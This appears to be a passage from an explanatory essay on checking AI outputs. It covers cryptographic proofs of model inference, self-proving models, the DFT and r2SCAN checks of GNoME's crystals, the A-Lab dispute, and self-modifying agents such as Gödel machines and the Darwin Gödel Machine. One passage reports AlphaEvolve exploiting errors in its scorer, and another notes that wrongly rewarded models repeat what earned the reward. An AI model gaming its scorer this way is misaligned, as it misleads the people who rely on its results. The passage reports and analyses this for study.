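2. **Proof.** The company runs the model on the customer's input and writes the computation as a large system of equations. It then produces a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy all the equations with this input and this output.
3. **Verification.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output, without needing the weights.

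Random tests can verify a result with less computation than repeating the work. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Several proof systems for language models use a related random test, called sumcheck, that works with committed values.

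These proofs usually also assume that the prover has limited computing power. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover, from arguments, which are sound only under this assumption. A commitment much shorter than the weights gives only the second kind of protection, because someone with unlimited computing power could find other weights that match it.

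### What these proofs cost

Reported costs vary enormously, partly because the systems run on different hardware and prove different things.

| System | Model | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | LLaMA-2-7B | about 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
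| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | about 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | *Sable* |

The first figure comes from *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking model outputs by other means. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested small models on CPUs instead of GPUs. The last row is converted from the figure in *Sable* (2026), 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token.

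*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. Both numbers look far too high. The estimate takes the times for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, 986 seconds to commit and 803 to prove, and multiplies them by 2,000. But a company can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment. *Sable* also gives zkLLM's proving time for a model of that size as 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, which implies that the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens. If the company waits until the answer is complete and proves it in one run, the proof should take minutes.

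Sable is 40 to 64 times more efficient than zkLLM by that measure, though part of the difference comes from a faster graphics chip. zkLLM's proofs hide the weights from the customer, a property known as zero knowledge that Sable's proofs don't yet have. But Sable specifies every rounding in the model, while zkLLM approximates some functions. This matters to a customer who wants to know exactly which computation the proof covers.

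Verifying a proof takes much less computation than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.36 seconds to verify a 183-kilobyte zkLLM proof. It also proposes a faster protocol, in which the company commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification about 12, but the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes. This spot check can miss cheating that affects only values off the path, so it suits customers who can check many answers and penalise a company they catch cheating.

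Companies might also want to prove how they trained a model, which is harder. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving one 512-token test of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, after roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. A full training run processes far more text.

### The right model can still give a wrong answer

A proof of execution certifies that the committed model produced a given output from a given input, but that output can still be wrong. Suppose a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46, the largest number that divides both, and the model answers 4. The right answer is 2, but the proof will still pass because the model did produce 4. The commitment also doesn't show that the model is any good. To establish that, somebody has to test the model and confirm that the tested weights match the commitment.

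Commitments can also record that somebody checked an answer. Avni and colleagues propose that whoever acts on an AI system's output first commit to a record of the question, the rules, the output, its proof and the version of the checker. The commitment goes on a ledger that people can add to but not alter, and whoever made the commitment reveals the proof only during an audit. This would prevent anyone from inventing a check after something had gone wrong.

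### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give each answer together with a proof that the answer is right. Their example is also the greatest common divisor. For 240 and 46, the model would return 2 and the pair of numbers −9 and 47. The verifier checks that 2 divides both inputs and that

−9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2

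Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 2, so no common divisor is larger than 2. If a model answers 4, the verifier rejects it because 4 doesn't divide 46. If it answers 1, no pair of whole numbers can work, because the left-hand side is always even.

The verifier is sound for every input and every model, including one designed to deceive. Amit and colleagues separately measure how often a particular model can prove its answers, averaged over typical inputs, and call this the model's verifiability. If the verifier accepts a model's answer with probability *β*, and accepts a false answer with probability at most *s*, then the model is correct with probability at least *β* − *s*. In this example *s* is zero.

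The team trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model is right 98.8% of the time but proves only 60.3% of its answers. A user who relies on the verifier has to discard the 38.5% of answers that are correct but unproved, because the user can't tell them from wrong ones. Including intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for the problem, in the training examples removed most of this loss. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they had not merely learned to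 copy the algorithm for short cases.

Euclid's algorithm solves this problem faster than any neural network, so the experiment only demonstrates the method. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, team member Paradise (2026) points out that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This class is very wide, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any model can learn to produce the proofs, and for the hardest problems the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

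The method also needs a separately trained model for each task and a verifier that a person has designed and proved sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier too, which would extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write one. But training a verifier doesn't prove that it rejects every wrong answer.

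## Checking predicted materials with density functional theory: the GNoME case

An AI system that predicts a new crystal can't supply a proof that the crystal will be stable in a laboratory. Researchers usually check such predictions by computing the material's energy with density functional theory (DFT). DFT calculations are approximate, so unlike an exact check of a whole-number answer, they can give a wrong result even when the program runs correctly.

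The best-known case is GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), a Google DeepMind project. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) reported 381,000 new stable crystals, about eight times the 48,000 that all other work had found.

### What DFT computes

Each electron in a crystal repels all the others, so an exact calculation would have to follow them all together, which is impossible in practice for all but the smallest systems. DFT instead uses the electron density, the average amount of negative charge at each point. In principle the density determines the energy exactly, but nobody knows the formula for one part of that energy. Every calculation therefore approximates that part with a formula called a functional.

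GNoME used a functional called PBE, which estimates the unknown part from the density at each point and how steeply the density changes there. A newer functional, r2SCAN, also uses information about the electrons' kinetic energy. On average, it predicts the energy of forming a compound from its elements more accurately, but Merchant and colleagues report that r2SCAN calculations take five times as long on average.

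The program starts from a proposed arrangement of atoms, moves them until the forces on them are nearly zero, and records the final energy. Researchers report the energy per atom in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

### Stability depends on the competition

A crystal is stable only if its energy is at least as low as that of any mixture of other materials with the same overall composition. Otherwise, it could release energy by separating into them. The lowest energies that known materials can reach at each composition, alone or mixed, form the convex hull. A candidate's decomposition energy is its energy minus that of the lowest-energy competing mixture, and zero or below counts as stable.

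Suppose two elements, A and B, each have an energy of 0, a known compound AB has an energy of −0.40 eV per atom, and a proposed crystal A₃B has −0.23. The crystal's four atoms could instead separate into two atoms of A and one unit of AB, with a total energy of 2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.40) = −0.80 eV, or −0.20 eV per atom. On a graph of energy against composition, −0.20 is the value at A₃B on the straight line from A to AB. The candidate lies 0.03 eV per atom below the line, so it counts as stable.

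Now somebody finds A₂B, with an energy of −0.36 per atom. The same four atoms could form one unit of A₂B with one atom of A left over, for a total energy of 3 × (−0.36) = −1.08, or −0.27 per atom.

| Known materials | Best mixture for A₃B | Energy of the mixture | Decomposition energy of A₃B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, AB | A and AB | −0.20 | −0.03 | stable |
| A, B, AB, A₂B | A and A₂B | −0.27 | +0.04 | unstable |

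The candidate's energy is the same in both rows. Adding a material can lower the hull but never raise it, so new discoveries can turn a stable verdict into an unstable one but not the reverse. Finding a lower-energy mixture certifies that a candidate is unstable, at least within the model. Nobody can certify that a candidate is stable, because that would require ruling out every such mixture, and nobody has a complete list of materials. GNoME's own discoveries displaced at least 5,000 materials that earlier databases had listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect that later discoveries could displace some of GNoME's.

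### GNoME's loop and its hit rate

GNoME searched for candidates in rounds.

1. A program generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. It could also replace only some of the atoms of an element, which produced more varied structures. Over the whole project this gave more than a billion candidates.
2. A graph network predicted each candidate's energy. This kind of neural network represents a crystal as a set of points, one for each atom, with links between atoms that are close together. The team trained ten such networks and used the median of their predictions.
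3. The team ran DFT on the most promising candidates, using PBE.
4. The new energies became training data for the next networks, and the stable crystals became starting points for further swaps.

The hit rate is the share of candidates checked with DFT that turn out to be stable compared with the materials in the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. Over six rounds it rose from under 6% to over 80%, which reduced the number of DFT calculations needed to find one stable crystal from about 17 to little more than one.

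A separate search started from chemical formulas alone. For each formula the network predicted was promising, the program tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms. The hit rate for these formulas rose from under 3% to 33%.

The networks' average error also fell, from 21 to 11 meV per atom, but this error is measured against DFT results, not real crystals. The hit rate likewise measures how well the networks predict DFT results. If PBE makes a compound look too stable, a well-trained network will reproduce that mistake, and the loop will count the compound as a hit.

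Accounts of GNoME use several totals, which count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Structures that are stable compared with the materials in earlier databases |
| 381,000 | New entries still on the hull after GNoME's discoveries compete with one another |
| 421,000 | All crystals on that hull, including about 40,000 from earlier work |
| 554,054 | Rows in a later public release with a looser criterion |

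The count fell from 2.2 million to 381,000 because, as in the A₃B example, most of the new structures were above the hull once the other new structures were included. The later release includes materials up to 1 meV per atom above the hull, whereas the documented tolerance had been 0.05 meV. Some of its entries are therefore slightly unstable even by the calculation that produced them.

### Recomputing the energies with r2SCAN

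AlphaEvolve, the program-writing search described earlier, exploited errors in its scorer. GNoME could have had a similar problem simply through selection, because a search that keeps the candidates with the lowest PBE energies tends to collect those whose stability PBE overestimates. Repeating the check with a functional that the search never used is one way to detect this.

Merchant and colleagues repeated the stability calculations with r2SCAN instead of PBE. Of GNoME's two- and three-element materials, 84% remained stable, compared with 90% in the Materials Project. Of the four-element materials they tested, 86.8% remained stable. Most of the discoveries therefore don't depend on the choice of PBE, although GNoME's lower survival rate fits the idea that the search favoured some of PBE's errors.

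These averages combine kinds of material with very different results. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r²SCAN stability verdicts*, analysed the 139,541 GNoME materials for which Google DeepMind had released r2SCAN results. The paper is an October 2026 preprint with public code, written solely by the founder of a materials-informatics company. Aduru counted how often a material released as stable under PBE was unstable under r2SCAN, which measures disagreement between the two methods rather than errors about real materials.

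| Materials | Unstable against the Materials Project hull | Unstable against a fuller hull |
|---|---|---|
| All 139,541 | 13.0% | 25.8% |
| Four-element oxides with a 3d metal and no lanthanide | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Four-element intermetallics with neither | 4.0% | 14.5% |

The 3d metals are the elements from scandium to zinc in the periodic table, including iron, cobalt and nickel. Lanthanides are the rare-earth elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Intermetallics are, roughly, compounds of metals with one another.

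The overall rate nearly doubles against the fuller hull, which appears to include GNoME's other discoveries. Google DeepMind has not documented how it built that hull, so the exact figures in the last column are uncertain. Aduru's survival rates against the smaller hull are within about 1.3 percentage points of the published 84% and 86.8%, which suggests that the published test used the smaller hull. But the claim of 381,000 new stable crystals is based on a hull that includes GNoME's own discoveries, so the r2SCAN test was probably easier to pass than a test of that claim would have been.

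How often r2SCAN changes the stability classification depends on a material's distance from the hull as well as its chemistry. Among four-element oxides with a 3d metal, the classification changed for 40.1% of those within 10 meV of the hull, but for only 11.1% of those 50 to 100 meV below it. For intermetallics without a 3d metal, the figures were 15.9% and 0.5%.

Materials containing iron had the highest rate of any element, 42.8%. One possible reason is that r2SCAN and related functionals overestimate magnetism in some metals. Aduru cites a study in which r2SCAN overestimated the magnetic moment of iron by 24%, but does not test this explanation for the GNoME materials. The two procedures also differ in ways other than the functional. For example, the PBE procedure includes a correction for certain metals in oxides and fluorides.

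r2SCAN can be wrong when its result differs from PBE's. Aduru cites an earlier comparison with experiment on 646 reactions in which compounds break down into other compounds. The average error was 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 meV for SCAN, the functional from which r2SCAN developed. Both errors are larger than the 30 meV by which A₃B first counted as stable. Researchers therefore can't tell from either calculation alone whether a material reported to lie a few meV below the hull is stable in reality.

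Agreement between two checks can also mislead, as it did when two Lean kernels shared a fault. GNoME's PBE and r2SCAN calculations both started with the magnetic moments of all the atoms pointing in the same direction, because trying other arrangements would have taken too much computation. If a material or one of its competitors has a lower energy in another arrangement, both calculations may miss that lower energy.

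It is less clear how much GNoME's search favoured PBE's errors. Aduru found that 14.9% of Materials Project entries changed from stable to unstable under r2SCAN, compared with 13.0% of GNoME's, which reverses the published comparison. When he compared materials with similar chemistry, GNoME's rate was one or two percentage points higher. It was much higher for four-element oxides with a 3d metal, at 30.7% against 13.3%. But he calls this comparison exploratory, and the Materials Project has r2SCAN results for relatively few of the materials that compete with oxides. Any selection effect looks small on average, but it may be large in some families of oxides.

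The recomputation provides almost no evidence about the materials with the most elements. Merchant and colleagues present crystals with five or more elements as one of GNoME's main advances, because these had been difficult for earlier searches. The r2SCAN results that Google DeepMind released correspond to only 229 of the 177,392 five-element entries and none of the 4,792 six-element ones. Five- and six-element materials make up about a third of the released GNoME entries.

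### Stable, new, makeable and useful

A material on the hull is stable according to a particular calculation. That calculation doesn't establish whether the material is new, can be made or would be useful.

DFT databases describe ordered crystals at absolute zero, with one element at each position. In many real crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random. This disorder contributes entropy, which makes the crystal more stable as the temperature rises. If two metals each fill half of these positions completely at random, the entropy lowers the free energy by *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 per position, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, a plausible furnace temperature, this is about 60 meV. If a quarter of all the atoms are in such positions, the entropy lowers the crystal's free energy by about 15 meV per atom relative to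 its ordered version.

That is enough to change many verdicts on stability, because half of the four-element oxides with a 3d metal in Aduru's analysis were less than about 21 meV below the PBE hull. Atomic vibrations also contribute to the free energy, and some structures that look stable with their atoms held still would distort once the atoms could vibrate. Merchant and colleagues list vibrations, disorder and transitions between competing structures among the open problems.

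Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. This is good evidence that the method can predict real materials. The matches are only about 0.2% of the 381,000 structures, but this figure doesn't show whether the method's success rate is high or low. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, and experimenters tend to choose compounds they expect to be able to make.

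The team also looked at 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since GNoME's starting data was taken in 2021. GNoME had found 2,202 of them, and its predicted structure matched the one in the database for 91% of those. This shows that GNoME can predict what other researchers will add to the database, though an entry can come from a calculation rather than an experiment.

A material can be absent from every database and still differ only slightly from a known one. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared several ways of proposing materials that were not in the Materials Project. Swapping ions in known compounds produced stable materials 9.2% of the time, against 3.0% for MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystals from scratch. But many of the materials proposed by ion swapping closely resembled known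 compounds. A search that aims for the largest number of stable materials will therefore tend to produce small variations on known materials.

The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri made a similar complaint about GNoME in 2024. According to *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the two argued that many of the proposals are trivial variants of known materials, less symmetrical versions of known structures, or implausible combinations of many elements. They also questioned how many entries are new, credible and useful at once.

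The GNoME paper contains some evidence against the charge of triviality. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structure types, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. However, such counts can include small distortions of one structure as separate types. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped experimental crystals by overall similarity, the ten largest groups contained an average of 44 symmetry classes each.

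Nguyen and colleagues then compared 5,000 publicly released GNoME structures with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which records crystals that people have made. They found that 60.6% of later experimental crystals fell within groups based on crystals known by 2010, compared with 36.4% of the GNoME structures and 35.8% of the purely theoretical entries in the Materials Project. So GNoME's structures are about as unusual as those from ordinary computational searches, and more unusual than the crystals that experimenters make.

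None of the 5,000 structures shared a chemical formula with any ICSD entry since 1980. Nguyen and colleagues present this as partial support for Cheetham and Seshadri, but the support is weak because GNoME's main search deliberately excluded compositions already in the Materials Project or another large database. The combinations of elements are stronger evidence. For example, one formula in the sample combines dysprosium, holmium, aluminium, osmium, palladium and platinum.

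The elements in the materials Aduru analyzed raise the same doubt about usefulness. Iridium, one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust, appears in 15,680 of the recomputed materials, more than oxygen (13,668). Another 7,350 contain technetium, which has no stable isotope. Google DeepMind did not choose the recomputed materials at random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole release. But thousands of entries have little prospect of practical use, even if every calculated energy is right.

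Merchant and colleagues searched for useful materials by filtering on calculated properties. They identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which could be used in batteries, and about 52,000 layered materials, which are of interest for electronics. The filters are a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but a battery researcher would still have to make each material and measure how well it conducts.

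Several groups have tried to predict directly which materials people can make. In *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on crystals that people had made and on theoretical ones that might or might not be possible to make. Their filter kept 92,310 of GNoME's 554,054 entries, or 17%.

The same paper lists 17 GNoME entries that match crystals already made in a laboratory. The filter kept 11 and rejected six. Four of the 17 are nearly identical compounds of ruthenium, oxygen and a rare-earth element, yet the filter kept the one with holmium and rejected those with dysprosium, thulium and lutetium. Such scores can help set priorities, but a low score is weak evidence that a material can't be made.

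### The A-Lab and what counts as a new compound

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, researchers in Berkeley, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that a robotic laboratory had made dozens of predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how this laboratory, the A-Lab, works. Models trained on published recipes choose the starting powders and temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Other models infer from the scattering pattern which crystals the product contains. If the target isn't the main product, the system may try another recipe.

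The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London, Leeman, Liu and colleagues, disputed this in March 2024 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Their abstract gives the claim as 43 new materials, apparently including two that people obtained by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's samples. They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds that the calculations had predicted.

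Such a mistake can easily arise from DFT databases. Suppose chemists have long known a compound in which two metals share positions at random. A database that can represent only ordered crystals may contain a version with each metal in its own position, marked as theoretical because nobody has reported that exact structure from an experiment. A laboratory that tries to make this supposedly new ordered compound may then produce the known disordered one. The two can have similar X-ray patterns, so the synthesis may be wrongly counted as a success in an automated analysis.

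In January 2026, the A-Lab team published a correction explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data, leaving 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the successes; the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the reanalysis after the original publication.

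The correction settles part of the dispute. There is now reasonable evidence that the A-Lab made 36 of its targets by the corrected paper's standard, which counts either an ordered or a partly disordered version as a success. A success therefore doesn't show that the predicted ordered crystal exists. Many samples also contain prominent by-products. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets, so Leeman and colleagues were largely right about novelty. The old figures still circulate. For example, the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

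The A-Lab's 57 targets came from the Materials Project, and the team used Google DeepMind's data only to cross-check their stability, so the work was not an experimental test of GNoME, although people sometimes cite it as one. The team also excluded radioactive and toxic elements and the rarer metals, including iridium and platinum, and required targets that would survive in air. The A-Lab's 63% success rate is therefore weak evidence about GNoME's more exotic predictions.

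The researchers saw no clear relationship between a target's DFT-calculated decomposition energy and whether the A-Lab made it. All the targets were on the hull or within 10 meV of it. Within that range, the calculated energy was little help in choosing what to make, though stability may still matter over a wider range.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 targets. Slow reactions were the main obstacle for 11 of them, and heating for longer or at a higher temperature might help. One failed because a starting material evaporated, one because the sample melted and became a glass, and one because the target itself was slightly unstable. For the other three, the team suspects the calculations were wrong.

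One of these three was La₅Mn₅O₁₆. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT puts 120 meV per atom above the hull. If DFT gave LaMnO₃ a realistic energy, the target would no longer be predicted to be stable. This is the reverse of the A₂B example, because the competing compound was already known but its calculated energy was too high.

### Spending a limited budget

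Suppose a group has 1,000 GNoME candidates and the resources to recompute 200 of them and try to make ten. Several steps take little effort and should come first.

1. Decide what would count as success. The group should specify the property it needs, whether a disordered version is acceptable, and whether "new" means absent from a database or from the scientific literature.
2. Remove materials that the laboratory can't handle or that would be too expensive to use. The A-Lab team cut 432 candidates to 146 by requiring stability in air, then chose 57 for which starting materials were readily available.
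3. Rebuild the hull with the latest entries from several databases. This uses energies that other people have already calculated, and it may reveal an equivalent of A₂B without any new DFT.
4. Search the literature for the same elements in similar proportions, including disordered compounds. A match can save the group from announcing a known material as a discovery.

For the 200 recomputations, Aduru compared ways to choose which verdicts to recheck when the budget covers only 20% of the materials. The table shows the share of all disagreements that each method found.

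| How to choose the 20% | Disagreements found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.0% |
| By chemistry alone | 37.6% |
| Closest to the hull first | 40.4% |
| By both | 45.8% |

The average rate suggests that recomputation would change the verdict on about 130 of the 1,000 candidates. Recomputing 200 at random would find about 26 of these, while choosing the 200 with the combined method would find about 60 and leave about 70 among the other 800. The actual numbers depend on the candidates' chemistry, and Aduru tested the method only on GNoME data.

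This ranking suits a database maintainer looking for doubtful entries. A laboratory choosing ten targets should recompute a material only if the result could change its choice. An iron oxide that is 5 meV below the hull and has the right properties is worth recomputing. There is less reason to recompute an intermetallic that is 80 meV below the hull, or any material that the laboratory wouldn't make even if it were stable.

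The group also has to recompute the energies of the main competing materials with r2SCAN, because a candidate's r2SCAN energy can't be compared directly with its competitors' PBE energies. For materials with magnetic elements, it should try more than one magnetic pattern. If the two functionals give conflicting results for a valuable candidate, the group can still try to make it, provided it plans for a higher risk of failure.

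When choosing the final ten, it makes sense to favour structures similar to ones already made, unless the aim is to explore unfamiliar chemistry. Nguyen and colleagues propose a score for this, based on whether a candidate belongs to a familiar structural group and has a formula that experimenters have reported. They describe the score as a way to set priorities, not a probability of success. As a next experiment, they suggest trying to make targets from across the range of scores. A small group could do this on a smaller scale by reserving two of its ten places for lower-ranked candidates, because otherwise it won't learn whether the ranking works.

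Each target also needs several recipes. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes on 57 targets, about six for each, and 30% produced the target. If every recipe had a 30% chance of success, at least one of six would work about 88% of the time, but the A-Lab obtained 63% of its targets. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, so after five or six varied recipes have failed, it is usually better to try a different target.

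A person should check the X-ray analysis of every apparent success, comparing the pattern with known compounds and with disordered versions of the target. Szymanski and colleagues recommend adding other techniques, such as electron microscopy. Recording failures in detail is also useful. When the A-Lab could not make YbMoO₄, the team traced the problem to a poor setting in the Materials Project's calculations that made ytterbium oxide, a common compound, look less stable than it is. Correcting one such setting can change the predicted stability of every candidate that competes with that compound.

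## Using a checker inside a self-improving system

GNoME used DFT calculations both to determine which candidates counted as stable and to train the networks that chose the next candidates. A self-improving AI system can likewise use a checker both to test whether a change to its own code should be allowed and to supply the reward from which a model learns. A mistaken approval lets through one bad change, though that change may affect all later ones, while a model that is wrongly rewarded learns to repeat whatever earned the reward.

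### A machine that proves its rewrites useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program has two parts at the start. A problem solver interacts with the environment, while a proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof about it. A utility function defines "useful", typically as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher has to prove a statement of this form:

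*u*(switch to the new program at time *t*) > *u*(keep running the current program)

"Keep running" includes searching for better rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

The machine can prove this only if its axioms describe everything relevant:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
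- **Rewards:** which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what each computation costs.
- **Environment:** how the world may respond to the machine's outputs.
- **Mathematics:** arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.
- **Initial state:** the machine's own starting code.
- **Utility:** the overall goal.

The hardware and starting code are finite, and engineers can describe them exactly, but the environment is much harder to describe. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to list many possible environments, but a list long enough to include the real one may be too vague for the machine to prove anything useful, and a shorter list may leave the real one out. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly state that pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward, the machine can validly prove that it should do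 nothing else.

The search is also impractical. The initial searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs and gives more time to shorter ones. In a language with ten instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the time. If that program could write the proof in a millisecond, the search might take about three billion years to finish running it. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the first proof.

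Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help, unless one makes restrictive assumptions. For example, a tool for running tests seems helpful to a coding agent, but may confuse it in a setup the tool wasn't designed for. The effect depends on how a trained model reacts to the tool, and no set of axioms predicts that. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) suggests that language-model agents have made Gödel machines feasible. That overstates the progress, because the best-known of these systems drop the requirement for proof.

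### Löb's theorem

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power, a machine that replaced its proof searcher would have to trust the proofs the new one would find, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits that trust.

Take a consistent formal theory T that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. Write □P for the statement, in T's own language, that T proves P. Löb's theorem is:

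If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". Anyone who trusts T believes this for every P, but Löb's theorem shows that T can prove it only when T can also prove P. If P is a contradiction, □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

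- (a) If T proves a statement, then T also proves that it does so.
- (b) T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P are true, then so is □Q.
- (c) T proves □P → □□P.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed by Gödel's method, which is equivalent in T to □L → P ("if T proves L, then P"). Now suppose T proves □P → P.

1. T proves L → (□L → P). By (a) and (b), it also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 1 gives □L → □P.
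3. Combining that with the assumption □P → P gives □L → P.
4. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By (a), T also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, studied what this means for an AI system that builds others like itself. They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents that approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

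Suppose agent A takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action achieves a goal G. A wants to build agent B with the same goal, theory and rule, because B will learn things that A doesn't know yet. A can't predict what B will do, so it tries to approve B in general.

1. From B's code, A can prove that if B takes an action *b*, then T proves "*b* achieves G".
2. To conclude that *b* really will achieve G, A needs the further step "if T proves that *b* achieves G, then *b* achieves G".
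3. This has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T already proves that *b* achieves G.
4. A can therefore approve B in this way only if T already proves that every action B might take will succeed. In that case, A gains little by leaving the decisions to B.

A also can't solve the problem by ruling out harmful actions. To show that B will never take a harmful action, A would have to prove that T contains no proof in favour of that action. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that T fails to prove something would also prove that T is consistent, which a consistent T can't do.

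A could reason in a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor could only approve one with a still weaker theory. If A's theory is five such steps above the weakest useful one, the chain ends after five successors.

Researchers have proposed several ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions from earlier work in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper itself suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

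That suggestion resembles proof-carrying code. If B sends A the complete proof that *b* achieves G, A can check the proof step by step and reach the conclusion itself, without assuming that everything T proves is true. But A has to remain in place and check every proposal.

Some rewrites also avoid the problem because they change only the speed. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If the machine can prove that the new version finds exactly the same proofs sooner, it doesn't need to prove that either version is sound.

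Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including those common in game theory, become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid this. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility without needing a proof that it will succeed. Löb's theorem doesn't block such agents in the same way, and the paper sketches conditions under which they tile.

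These answers concern idealised agents and mostly cover successors that resemble their builders. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than the agent that builds it and still reliably pursue that agent's goals. A company that uses one language model to help train the next faces a problem closer to this version, and it has no proof of the kind Schmidhuber wanted.

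### Replacing the proof with a benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful. It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. Each iteration has four steps.

1. A fixed selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
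2. The parent examines the logs from its own benchmark tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts up to 200 programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages.

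| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
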